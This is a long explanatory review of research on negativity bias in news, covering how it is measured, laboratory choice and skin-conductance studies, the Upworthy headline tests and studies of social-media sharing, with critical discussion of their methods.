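# Negativity bias in news consumption and media attention: the empirical evidence

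## What is negativity bias in news, and how is it measured?

Negativity bias is the tendency to give negative information more attention or weight than positive information of similar magnitude. The term comes from psychology. *Attention-grabbing news coverage* quotes the definition by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who described a general bias in animals and humans based on both inborn predispositions and experience. Economists study a related bias called loss aversion, in which people mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining the same sum.

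"Similar size" has a clear meaning for sums of money but rarely for news. In *News, Politics, and Negativity*, Soroka and McAdams (2015) compare a unit of bad information with a unit of good information, then add "whatever a 'unit' of information might be". Every study in this field has to work around the lack of a common scale for events as different as a murder and a child's recovery from leukaemia.

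### Three separate claims

People who complain about bad news may mean that most news is negative, that audiences give more attention to negative news, or that coverage gives a false picture of the world, for instance by exaggerating a particular risk. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

News coverage can be mostly negative, readers can prefer negative stories, and reporting can exaggerate risks, and each of these can happen without the other two. In the week after a flood, nearly every story in a newspaper might be grim but accurate, while most readers turn first to the football results. In a quiet week, the paper might print nine stories about fêtes and one accurate story about a burglary, which everyone reads. Suppose that in another quiet week the tenth story wrongly reports a wave of burglaries, and hardly anyone reads it. The paper has then exaggerated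 a risk, although most of its stories are positive and readers showed no preference for the negative one.

The claim that news gives a false picture is the hardest to test because it needs a benchmark. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues point out in *What is Newsworthy?* (2024) that reporting events in proportion to how often they occur is not an appealing standard, because nobody wants a weather report that gives equal attention to snowy and sunny days in Los Angeles. Since all news is selective, a count of negative stories cannot show distortion without a standard for what an undistorted selection would look like.

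### Supply and demand

The supply-side explanation for negative news is journalists' norms, routines and selection rules, and the demand-side explanation is that audiences pay more attention to negative news.

According to Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, most work on political news has favoured supply-side explanations of negativity, which focus on journalists rather than audiences. One is that Vietnam and Watergate left American reporters distrustful of officials. Trussler and Soroka object that American history does little to explain negative coverage in other countries. An explanation based on reporters' routines applies more widely. A candidate gives much the same speech at every stop, so a reporter who needs something new each day writes about polls, blunders and quarrels. Soroka and McAdams add the press's role as a watchdog, since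 holding governments to account largely means finding problems. That role alone could lead an editor to fill a front page with bad news, whatever readers liked.

Supply and demand can also reinforce each other. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* notes that if people share negative articles more, journalists have an incentive to write more of them. *Manufacturing Pessimism* similarly argues that ranking algorithms reproduce and often intensify a preference for drama and negativity that newsrooms had long before social media. Journalists presumably also have whatever bias their readers have.

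It is hard to tell from observation whether readers seek out bad news or editors make it prominent. People can only choose among stories that someone has published, and they mostly see the ones at the top of the page. A most-read list full of bad news is therefore consistent with either explanation.

### Why bad news might attract attention

The evolutionary account holds that selection should favour brains that notice threats first, because an animal that overlooks a predator loses more than one that overlooks a meal. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults' Mental Health* connects this with the fight-or-flight response and cites evidence that even infants attend to and learn from negative information more than positive. If the account is right, the bias should appear in every society, in fast bodily reactions, and even for news that doesn't affect the viewer's life. The same article also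 describes a social-learning account, in which communities that feel threatened by uncertainty and conflict come to expect bad news and watch for it. This account predicts that the bias will differ between communities. A bias found everywhere would fit the evolutionary account better but would not prove it, since people everywhere may learn similar lessons.

Another account attributes the bias to surprise. People tend to be mildly optimistic, so bad news lies further from what they expect. Lamberson and Soroka (2024), in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, formalize this idea in a model where people and news media prioritize "outlying" information. The bias should therefore shift as expectations do. After a long slump, when people expect bad news, a good jobs report should stand out more than a bad one. The evolutionary account, at least in its simple form, does not predict this.

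Armona and colleagues tested a version of the surprise account on the supply of news, using summaries of American network evening broadcasts from 1968 to 2013. Their measure of newsworthiness is a score that statisticians use to grade forecasts:

S(F, ω) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[ω ≤ x])² dx

Here ω is the actual figure, F(x) is the probability people gave to a figure of x or lower, and the bracket equals 1 when ω is at or below x and 0 otherwise. If people were certain that unemployment would be 5%, the score is the distance between 5% and the actual figure. Actual figures of 5.4% and 4.6% would get the same score, so the measure doesn't distinguish good news from bad.

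Without this control, broadcasts were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen. With it, the difference fell to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the months without a rise include many with no change at all. Large increases are also more common than large decreases. The size of the change therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent preference for bad news. The remaining 2.4 points could still be a real bias that the data are too limited to confirm. The expectations in this test came from a statistical model of past unemployment, not from asking viewers, so the result does not depend on anyone being optimistic.

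The last account is that bad news is more useful. McCluskey, Swinnen and Vandemoortele (2015), in *You get what you want*, assume that readers are risk averse and that each extra unit of income adds less to their well-being than the one before. If well-being equals the natural logarithm of income, losing half one's income lowers well-being by 0.69 units, while gaining the same amount raises it by only 0.41. A warning of the loss is therefore worth more than a tip about the gain, so newspapers that serve their readers will print more warnings. If this account is right, people should care most about bad news that affects them and that they can act on, and much less about distant disasters.

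These accounts overlap, and Trussler and Soroka treat the evolutionary and decision-making versions as closely related. Evolution could have produced a general habit of noticing whatever is unexpected or useful. The accounts make different predictions mainly when good news is surprising or bad news is of no use to anyone.

### What each measure records

Story choice is the most direct test of demand. Researchers offer people a set of headlines and record which ones they open, as Trussler and Soroka did with a mock news page. This shows what people pick when they have alternatives, which may differ from what they say in surveys. It does not show why they picked a story, since the negative one may also be more important, and the researcher decides which stories are available. Soroka (2014), in *Reactions to News Content*, compared about two decades of newsstand sales of the Canadian magazine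 *Maclean's* with the tone of its covers, and found that negative covers sold more after he controlled for season and subject. Sales reflect real behaviour, but they combine all buyers, and the controls cannot remove every other difference between covers.

Researchers also measure bodily arousal. For skin conductance, they pass a tiny current between two electrodes on the fingers; sweat lets more of it through. Heart rate is harder to interpret because it slows with attention and quickens with arousal, and Soroka and McAdams have to assume that the slowing is the stronger effect. Skin conductance tracks how strong a reaction is, not whether it is pleasant, so Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, also recorded the muscle that draws down the brow. When they asked viewers how aroused they felt, the positive clips scored higher. Neither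 skin conductance nor heart rate measures preference, and laboratory viewers watch whatever comes next. Someone whose palms sweat at footage of a burning town might change the channel at home.

Websites record huge numbers of clicks during ordinary browsing. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times it was shown. When a website shows different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors, any systematic difference in the rate must come from the headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* uses tests of this kind. They are good evidence of how wording affects clicks, but they do not show whether readers prefer stories about bad events, because all the headlines lead to the same story. Clicks also happen before reading, so they measure momentary curiosity but not whether readers finished the article or were glad they opened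 it.

Time on the page and distance scrolled come closer to measuring reading than clicks do. But long articles take more time to read, a forgotten browser tab can be mistaken for deep interest, and the data include only people who had already clicked. Most-read lists usually count opened pages, so despite the name they are closer to a measure of clicks.

Engagement means visible responses to a post: reactions, comments and shares. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, treat reactions as fairly passive and private, and comments and shares as more active and public. People choose what to share partly based on what they want others to see them sharing. Raw counts also depend on how many people saw the post, which the platform's ranking system determines and outside researchers often cannot observe. A few posts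 also dominate the totals. In the six million Facebook posts that Talaga and colleagues collected, the mean number of reactions was 720 and the median was 85.

### How researchers code tone

Tone is how negative, neutral or positive a headline or story is. Researchers measure it with human coders, word lists or trained classifiers. Trussler and Soroka had several people rate each headline and averaged the ratings on a scale from −1 to +1. They treated disagreement between coders as a sign that the headline was ambiguous, rather than as a mistake. With a word list, a program calculates the share of words that appear in a dictionary of negative terms. This takes less work than human coding but ignores context, so a report on a cancer cure can be rated negative because of words like "cancer". A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and can then rate millions of texts,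 but it also reproduces any quirks in those examples.

All of these methods usually mix the negativity of an event with the negativity of the words used to describe it. "Factory closes with loss of 300 jobs" is bad news in any wording. "Jobless rate stuck at 5%" sounds worse than "Jobless rate unchanged at 5%", though both report the same figure. Talaga and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of negativity. Soroka and McAdams doubt that anyone can change a story's tone without changing something else, and their clip about a mother's assault on her baby illustrates the difficulty. So when average tone becomes more negative, the cause may be worse events, a more negative selection of events, or harsher wording.

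### How much news is negative?

Estimates of how negative the news is depend heavily on what is counted. The best-known high figure comes from *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020), which analysed more than 20,000 English-language articles from January to July 2020. It classed 91% of stories from major US outlets as negative, against 54% of those from major outlets elsewhere. (The blog post *America's bad news bias is a feature not a bug* gives 87% and 50% for the same research.) Adjusting for article length and week of publication reduced the gap from 37 percentage points to 25. Smaller US outlets were no more negative than the foreign ones, so the finding applies only to the largest US outlets.

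Topic mattered at least as much as country:

| Topic | Share negative, major non-US outlets | Extra in major US outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines | 24% | 45 points |
| Case counts | 69% | 19 points |
| Reopenings | 65% | 20 points |

The results also depend on the measure. The 91% comes from a classifier trained on 200 articles that people had marked as strongly positive or strongly negative. The phrases it treated as signs of a negative story included "White House". American outlets presumably mention the White House far more than Australian or Indian ones do, so some of the gap may reflect political subject matter rather than a more negative tone. On a plain count of negative words, the major US outlets were still more negative than the foreign ones, but by only 0.23 of a standard deviation. The two measures differ even more clearly on articles about vaccines in scientific journals.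 The classifier rated 65% of them negative, about average for the whole sample, while the word count put them a standard deviation below average in negativity.

Sacerdote and colleagues also counted stories about rising and falling case numbers. Major US outlets mentioned increases about six times as often as decreases, and the ratio was still above five to one while national cases were falling. That looks like good evidence of a skewed selection. But the same counts give major non-US outlets a ratio of more than thirteen to one, so on this measure the Americans were the more balanced group. (Cases were still climbing in some of the other countries, India among them, which accounts for part of this.)

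The paper attributes US negativity to reader demand, mainly because the most popular *New York Times* articles on COVID-19 were 1.5 standard deviations more negative than the sample average. This is weak support because the data on popular articles cover one newspaper for about a month, in September and October, after the main sample had ended. They also cannot separate what readers wanted from what editors promoted.

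Talaga and colleagues found a much lower negative share, 12.6%, in news organisations' Facebook posts. A pandemic is an unusually grim subject, and a classifier that must label every story positive or negative will find more negativity than one that labels posts only as negative or not negative.

Studying trends over time avoids some of these difficulties because researchers apply the same measure to every year. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used a language model to rate the sentiment of 23 million headlines from 47 popular US outlets and found that headlines became steadily more negative between 2000 and 2019. The mix of outlets changed over those years, but the pattern also held in the 18 outlets with headlines for the whole period. The model agreed with human labels 75% of the time, compared with 80% agreement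 between humans. Random errors of that size average out over millions of headlines, but errors that grow or shrink over the years, for example because headline style changes, would not.

Their figures for particular emotions are less reliable. Headlines expressing fear rose by 150% and those expressing anger by 104%, but the emotion model matched human labels only 39% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other only 36% of the time.

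Rozado and colleagues found that headlines began growing more negative at a faster rate around 2010. They suggest that this may be related to Facebook's "like" button and Twitter's "retweet" button, both introduced in 2009, and to the headline testing that media companies took up soon afterwards. They call this speculation, and their data don't test it. Headlines were already getting more negative before 2010, so these changes could explain at most the acceleration.

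## Do people choose and react more to negative news in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, the researcher decides which stories people can see and where they appear on the page, so an editor's choices don't influence the result. Some researchers observe which stories people choose, while others show everyone the same set of stories and record how their bodies respond.

### Choosing headlines

Trussler and Soroka recorded which headlines students at McGill University opened, but told them that the study would track their eyes as they watched television news. The researchers first asked them to spend a few minutes reading whatever they liked on a page of recent articles, supposedly to give the eye-tracking software a baseline. The software did not exist, but the researchers switched on the webcam lights to make the story convincing. They hoped that the ruse would stop students from picking more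 respectable stories, as people may do when they know that someone is studying their taste in news.

Each student saw 30 headlines in random order, drawn from a pool of 50 articles on Canadian politics from the previous two weeks. Coders had rated each headline's tone and sorted nearly all the articles into policy stories, about what a government or party proposes, and strategy stories, about polls, quarrels and who is winning. The students opened about three stories each. They then watched two television clips, which were included only to maintain the cover story, and answered a survey. All the figures below come from the 2013 conference version of the paper, which was published as a journal article in 2014. The conference version's text reports 100 students, but its statistical models include 111.

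Each step towards positive tone, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive, multiplied the odds that a student would open a story by 0.871. The odds were therefore about 24% lower for a clearly positive story than for a clearly negative one (0.871² ≈ 0.76). This effect was significant only at the 10% level. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 1.04 for the ratio between positive and negative stories, from a strong preference for negative stories to a very slight preference for positive ones. Trussler and Soroka also acknowledge that tone and topic become less significant in a stricter model that allows for differences between individual stories. That matters because, with only 50 headlines, a few unusually attractive ones could produce the whole effect.

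Position on the page had a larger effect than tone. Each row further down reduced the odds that a headline was chosen by about 3%, so moving it from the first row to the fifteenth reduced them by about 35%. The order was random, so the effect can't be due to better stories being at the top. Bad news can therefore look popular just because it is placed prominently.

The conference paper also prints the share of stories opened for each tone, and two of these percentages do not match the counts beside them:

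| Tone of headline | Times shown | Times opened | Share as printed | Share from the counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1,483 | 141 | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Neutral | 601 | 66 | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Positive | 1,275 | 108 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The printed shares fall steadily from negative to positive. In the corrected shares, neutral stories rank first, mostly because of a single headline, "Canada's promise needs to be kept", which students opened 16 of the 73 times they saw it. Without that headline, the neutral share is 9.5%, the same as the negative share. The remaining gap between negative and positive stories is one percentage point, about equal to its standard error. The misprints presumably don't affect the odds ratios, which are calculated from the individual choices.

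Tone made a difference only for strategy stories. The model predicts that students would open 10.3% of negative policy stories and 10.4% of positive ones, compared with 8.6% and 4.8% for strategy stories. This may be because the negative and positive strategy stories covered different subjects. Several negative ones were about an alleged voter-suppression scheme ("Robo-calls worse than Watergate, dirty trickster says"), while most positive ones reported a party's or politician's standing in the polls ("Poll shows Liberal rebound"). The students may have found a scandal more interesting than a poll. They showed no preference for negative news among policy stories, where both negative and positive stories covered budgets and immigration. It's also unclear how positive a poll headline looks to a reader, since a poll that is good for the Liberals is bad for their opponents.

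### Who picks the negative stories?

Trussler and Soroka conclude that politically interested people prefer negative stories more strongly than others do, and the published abstract repeats this. The conference figures give this little support, because the effect of tone grew only slightly with interest and the difference was far from significant. Interest did clearly affect the choice of topic. Among neutral stories, students with little interest in politics were predicted to open 11.5% of those about policy but only 4.9% of those about strategy, while very interested students were predicted to open both kinds at nearly equal rates.

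Nationality may have mattered more. The sample included 37 students from abroad, half of them American, and they showed no preference. The model predicts that they would open 10.7% of negative policy stories and 11.2% of positive ones, compared with 12.8% and 8.0% for Canadians. The difference between the two groups is again significant only at the 10% level. If it is real, it fits the view that people want bad news because it is useful, since trouble in Canadian politics matters more to people with a stake in it. It would be harder to explain if negative stories were simply more entertaining. Students who followed the news more closely showed no stronger preference, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to Canadians being more used to such stories.

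The time students had to read made no difference to how often they chose negative stories, which also counts against the usefulness account. They knew in advance whether they had five, seven or nine minutes. If they were choosing negative stories to learn about politics efficiently, they might have done so more when time was short.

In the survey, students said whether they thought the media were too negative and cynical about politicians. Those who agreed were about as likely as the others to open negative stories. Trussler and Soroka take this to mean that people choose negative news whatever they say they want. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because the estimate is so imprecise that the study could have missed a fairly strong link between opinions and choices. The question also doesn't quite measure what people want to read, since someone can think that reporters are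 too cynical and still want to know who made the fraudulent calls.

### Measuring bodily reactions

Studies that measure bodily reactions don't depend on what people are willing to admit. In a study that preceded the larger work, Soroka and McAdams showed 63 people seven stories from Canadian television news, with a minute of grey screen between them so that each reaction could fade. Everyone started with a fairly dull report on the Toronto Film Festival. The other six were a random selection from four positive and four negative stories, on subjects such as food banks, vaccine shortages and a new ambassador. Negative stories produced stronger and longer-lasting reactions.

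How far this shows a bias depends on whether the good news was as good as the bad news was bad. When students rated whole stories on a scale from −3 to +3, the two sets were equally far from neutral, at about 1.5 on average. But when other coders rated the same stories second by second, the negative ones averaged 1.4 points from neutral and the positive ones only 0.7. On those ratings, viewers may have reacted more to the negative stories because they were more extreme. (Raters with a negativity bias would also tend to judge bad moments as more extreme, so the ratings cannot settle the matter.)

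Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, used the method in 17 countries on six continents. Their 1,156 participants watched seven BBC World News stories on a laptop while wearing sensors on their fingers. As Warren (2019) explains in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market for happy stories*, five of the stories were international and the other two, one positive and one negative, were about the participant's own country.

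One sensor measured skin conductance, and another recorded blood volume pulse by shining light through a fingertip. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the finger, and so the amount of light that gets through, which shows when the heart beats. The researchers used this timing to calculate heart rate variability, or how much the heart rate fluctuates, and treated higher variability as a sign of attention. Skin conductance and heart rate variability were both higher on average during negative stories.

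A story's tone can change while it is running, for example when a report on a fire turns to the rescue. The researchers therefore also compared skin conductance with tone second by second. In simplified form, the model is:

change in skin conductance = b₁N + b₂ ln(t) + b₃N ln(t) + b₄L + b₅O

Here N is how negative the clip is at that second, t is the seconds since it began, L is the skin conductance a moment earlier, and O is the clip's place in the running order. The model compares each viewer only with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people sweat more than others.

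Dubèl and colleagues reanalysed the original data and got a standardised b₁ of 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.052), so an increase of one standard deviation in negativity goes with an increase of 0.042 standard deviations in the change in skin conductance. The interval is narrow because there are more than 640,000 observations. The value of b₃ is negative, so the effect weakens as a clip goes on. The whole model explains about 0.5% of the variation in these changes. Second-by-second skin readings are too noisy for any model to explain most of the variation, but the effect is still small.

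### Differences between countries and people

Dubèl and colleagues report that the effect was significant in nine of the 17 countries. This doesn't show that the other eight lack the bias, because with an average of 68 people per country, a small effect would often fail to reach significance even if it existed everywhere. The clips were also British. MinnPost's *Worldwide humans are more responsive to negative news study suggests* (2019) points out that viewers might have responded differently to the style of their own broadcasters, and that non-English speakers had to rely on captions.

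The variation between individuals is more striking. The researchers estimated how each person's reactions changed as a clip became more negative. Warren reports that most people reacted more strongly, but that many showed no change or reacted less strongly, and that these differences had little to do with where people lived. The weak link to location counts against the social-learning account, which predicts that communities will differ. The variation between individuals also limits the evolutionary account to a claim about an average tendency.

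Some of the variation must be noise. With only seven clips, a person with a typical bias could easily appear to have none because a positive clip happened to be about something they cared about. Testing the same people again with new clips would show how much of the variation lasts. It is probably not all noise, because users of the news app SmartNews show stable differences in what they click.

Political ideology does not reliably explain why some people react more strongly to negative news than others. Earlier research, mostly from the United States, suggested that people who react more strongly to negative things are more conservative. Fournier, Soroka and Nir (2020), in *Negativity Biases and Political Ideology*, tested this across 17 countries by comparing people's skin conductance with where they placed themselves between left and right. They used still images as well as news reports,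 and analysed the data by person, by stimulus and second by second. None of these analyses strongly supported the link.

Soroka and colleagues present the average worldwide bias toward negative news as one reason why news is mostly negative. They also see the differences between individuals as a reason to doubt that it has to be, and MinnPost quotes their advice that "news producers should not underestimate the audience for positive news content".

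### A replication in the Netherlands

Dubèl and colleagues repeated the skin conductance test with 97 people in the Netherlands. They used four of the original clips: a fire in a Peruvian town, food shortages in Niger, zoo gorillas returning to the wild, and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. They registered their analysis plan after collecting the data but before analysing them. The effect of negativity was 0.019, less than half the original effect, with a confidence interval from −0.019 to 0.056.

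This result is compatible with both the original estimate and no effect. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, lists it as successful. Dubèl and colleagues more cautiously call the evidence suggestive and accept that some readers will see a failed replication. They also combined their data with the original data and got a significant effect of 0.039, but only 6% of the combined observations were theirs, so this mostly counts the original study again.

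The Dutch study found clearer signs that negative news is unpleasant. On a nine-point scale where 9 was most negative, viewers rated the negative clips 7.55 and the positive clips 2.66. The muscle that draws down the brow was also more active during negative clips, although the preregistered test of this difference narrowly missed significance, while a simpler version was clearly significant. Viewers' self-reported arousal had almost no correlation with their skin conductance (0.03).

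### Does arousal mean demand?

Using these experiments to explain negative news by audience demand depends on the assumptions that viewers who are more aroused by a story are paying more attention to it, and that people who pay attention to a story in a laboratory would choose it at home. In *The Psychophysiology of News Avoidance*, Carbone, Soroka and Dunaway (2024) question the first assumption, which Soroka had relied on in his earlier work. In the experiment whose data they use, the same stories probably held some viewers' attention and made others want to avoid them, and a sensor on the finger could give the same reading for both groups.

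People's reactions to bad news are weak evidence that it attracts them, because the same reactions could plausibly make them switch it off. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant feelings they measured could lead to news fatigue and eventually to avoidance. They recommend experiments in which people can opt out of negative stories.

The optimistic conclusion about positive news has the same weakness. A weak reaction to bad news does not show that a person would rather watch positive news, just as a strong reaction does not show that the person wants more bad news. Some of the people who barely reacted to the negative clips may have been bored by all seven clips.

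Avoidance could also make demand for bad news look stronger than it is. If people who find bad news distressing stop following the news, the remaining audience will be people who tolerate or enjoy it. Editors who study that audience would then see a stronger taste for bad news than exists in the whole population. The McGill experiment partly avoids this problem because even students who would normally have skipped all 30 headlines had to pick one, but it offered only stories about politics.

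## Do negative headlines and stories win more clicks, reactions and shares?

Websites and social media platforms record what millions of people do with news outside the laboratory. The best-known evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for headlines designed to spread on social media. At its peak, it reached more people than the *New York Times*.

### Upworthy's headline tests

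Upworthy's editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones by showing different headlines to randomly chosen visitors and counting the clicks. The company later let researchers publish its records.

Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these records to test whether negative words attract clicks. Their paper is a registered report, which means that the journal provisionally accepted the analysis plan before the researchers received the main data, in this case 22,743 tests. They had developed the plan on a separate sample of 4,873 tests. They therefore couldn't try several analyses on the main data and publish whichever gave the most striking result.

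The figure of 22,743 is the number of tests, and each test in the first sample had about 16,670 visitors on average. Many tests varied only the picture beside the headline, so the researchers dropped every test that had just one headline. That left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, which were shown 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

For each headline, a program calculated the share of words that appeared in a list of 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and the share that appeared in a list of 620 positive ones. It also allowed for negation, so "not happy" counted as negative. The researchers then fitted this model:

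logit(θᵢⱼ) = α + αᵢ + β₁Positiveᵢⱼ + β₂Negativeᵢⱼ + γ₁Lengthᵢⱼ + γ₂Complexityᵢⱼ + γ₃Ageᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the probability that a visitor clicks on headline j for story i, and logit(θ) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). The term αᵢ gives each story its own baseline, since some stories are more interesting than others. Age is the number of days since Upworthy's first test.

The estimated coefficient for the share of negative words was 0.015 (99% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.018), so an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the odds of a click by 1.5%. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

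These changes are relative to a low average click-through rate of 1.39%, or 139 clicks per 10,000 showings. One negative word would raise that to about 142 clicks. Over 100 million showings, the increase would bring a publisher about 32,000 extra clicks. Making a headline longer had a larger effect (0.040 per standard deviation) than making it more negative.

The researchers also fitted a model in which the effects of negative and positive words could vary between stories. The estimated effects were 0.018 for negative words and −0.017 for positive ones. By these estimates, positive words deterred readers about as much as negative words attracted them.

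Upworthy marketed itself as a positive news outlet, so its visitors presumably had some taste for cheerful stories. They still clicked more on negative headlines, which may make the result more impressive. It's also what the surprise account of negativity bias would predict, because a gloomy headline stands out more on a cheerful website.

### What the headline tests isolate

All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the tests isolate the effect of wording and can't show whether people prefer stories on negative topics to stories on positive ones.

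Robertson and colleagues also compared topics, but this separate comparison was not randomised. Upworthy stories about entertainment drew more clicks than stories about government and the economy, although negative words increased clicks most in headlines about government and the economy.

Random assignment shows that one headline beat another, but not which of the differences between them was responsible. The editors who wrote the headlines didn't change one word at a time. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The alternative, which asked people who support the troops to spare 12 minutes, got 0.21%. The first headline is more negative, but it also gives much more information about the story, while the second gives no sign that the story involves rape. Headlines can differ in how much of a bad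 event they reveal, as well as in how harshly they describe it. Averaging over thousands of tests removes many accidental differences, but not those that regularly accompany negative words.

The word list is also crude, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's ratings of the same headlines. Such random errors usually make an effect look smaller, so headlines that readers themselves find negative may have a larger advantage than estimated.

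### Sadness, fear and anger

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing sadness, fear and anger would raise clicks and that words expressing joy would lower them. As predicted, an increase of one standard deviation in sadness raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, and the same increase in joy lowered them by 0.9%. Contrary to the prediction, fear lowered the odds by 0.7%. The estimate for anger was almost zero but too imprecise to pass the researchers' strict test for no effect, so they called it inconclusive.

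The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. Their scoring method is another reason for caution. A headline's fear score was the share of its emotional words that expressed fear, and the scores for eight emotions added up to 100%, so a headline could score higher on fear only by scoring lower on another emotion. The researchers also left out headlines with no emotional words. The result therefore suggests that fearful headlines did worse than headlines with certain other emotions, but it doesn't show that adding a frightening word to a neutral headline would reduce clicks.

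### A fault in the archive

After the archive had become a popular source of data, a researcher noticed that some headlines had appeared much more often than others in the same test, which random assignment should rarely produce. Matias, a Cornell professor who helped publish the archive, thinks the cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache probably served everyone a page with one headline until that copy expired, then did the same with the next. People who visited at different times would then have seen different headlines, so a headline could have won because of when it appeared.

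*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. It advises researchers to exclude these tests from studies of cause and effect. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results when they did so. Matias points out that a few thousand faulty tests could hardly overturn a finding that rests on so many others.

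Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also analysed the Upworthy tests in a registered report. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words raised the click-through rate. Excluding the faulty tests barely changed their results either. The finding is therefore unlikely to depend on one team's choice of method. But both teams used the same archive, so their agreement doesn't show whether readers of other websites respond the same way.

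### Other websites and other readers

Negative wording does not seem to work everywhere. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms around the world and reports no average effect of negative language. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why. These results are compatible with a real effect at Upworthy, but they mean that Upworthy is a poor guide to news websites in general.

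The same paper offers an explanation based on five experiments with 8,369 people. Those looking for credible news tended to see negative headlines as manipulative, which made them less interested in reading on. For people who wanted to enjoy themselves, the same language could make a story more appealing. The experiments measured how likely people said they were to read an article, not whether they clicked. If the explanation is right, Upworthy's visitors may have been looking for entertainment.

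Readers' apparent preference for bad news may partly be a preference for bad news about groups they don't belong to. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* analyzes 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy archive. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, and negative language combined with a mention of a social group raised it by 9.9%. Negativity about groups that readers did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own groups.

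### Are negative articles shared more?

The strongest evidence that people share negative news more comes from *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 95,282 articles that the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* published between 2019 and 2021. They then counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each article, 579 million in total and nearly all on Facebook. A program classed each article as negative or positive by averaging the scores of its emotional words.

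Negative articles got 91% more shares overall, 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter. The Facebook advantage ranged from 30% to 150% across newspapers and was larger for the two right-leaning papers (122%) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%). The Twitter advantage rose to 61% when the researchers counted retweets as well as original tweets.

Their method, doubly robust estimation, combines a model of what makes an article widely shared with a model of what makes it likely to be negative. The estimate is unbiased if either model is correct, provided the researchers measured everything that affects both tone and sharing. They adjusted for publication date, length and writing style, and negative articles still had a significant advantage when they also adjusted for topic. But they didn't measure how important an event was or how prominently the newspaper displayed the story. The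 collapse of a large bank is bad news, and people would share it widely however the reporter worded it, because it affects them. Negativity may therefore account for only part of the estimated 91% difference in sharing.

As with clicks at Upworthy, the effect of negativity depended on what the article was about. Negativity generally boosted articles more when they were about politicians and groups on the opposite political side from the newspaper, although this pattern was statistically significant in only five of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform. Its effect on sports articles was mixed.

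Earlier research is mixed on whether negative news spreads further. Watson and colleagues cite Dutch research in which positivity predicted shares better than negativity did, and a study of the *New York Times* in which positive articles were more likely to make the most-emailed list.

### Six million Facebook posts

Talaga and colleagues studied 6,081,134 Facebook posts published from January 2020 to April 2024 by 97 news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions than other posts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%) and about 13% fewer comments (4% to 21%), but the number of shares did not differ significantly overall. For posts about politics, the gaps were slightly larger, at 17% for reactions and 18% for comments.

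The researchers' estimate that 12.6% of posts are negative is for a typical outlet on a typical day, so the outlets that post most don't dominate the result. In the raw data, 14.8% of posts are negative. American political posts had about 40% lower odds of being negative than political posts in the other countries. This surprised the researchers, because American news media are polarised and mostly commercial, and public broadcasting there is weak.

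Negative posts may have received fewer reactions partly because some people feel awkward clicking any Facebook reaction, even "sad" or "angry", under a report of a child's death. The data combined all the reactions, so the researchers couldn't check whether negative posts attracted more anger and fewer likes. They also didn't know how many people saw each post, so Facebook's ranking system may have caused some of the shortfall by showing negative posts to fewer people.

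### Can the findings be reconciled?

Different emotions seem to drive clicking and sharing, which may explain some of the conflict. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* covers nearly 30 million posts by 182 news sources from 2011 to 2020. Negative posts that expressed strong arousal, such as angry or fearful ones, got 5% to 6% more reposts at the most partisan sources and 1.5% more at balanced ones. At Upworthy, sadness attracted clicks but fear did not. This fits the suggestion that fear and anger matter more for sharing, although the two datasets come from different outlets and used different measures.

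A difference in behaviour cannot explain the conflict over Facebook shares, where one team found that negative articles had a 98% advantage and the other found no significant difference. The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Watson and colleagues | Talaga and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares counted | Posts by any user that link to the article | Shares of the outlet's own post |
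| Test for negativity | Average score of emotional words in the article | Classifier that looks for negative events or wording in the post |
| Comparison group | Positive articles | Neutral and positive posts |
| Share classed as negative | 29% to 42%, depending on the newspaper | 12.6% |
| Outlets | 4 in two countries | 97 in six countries |

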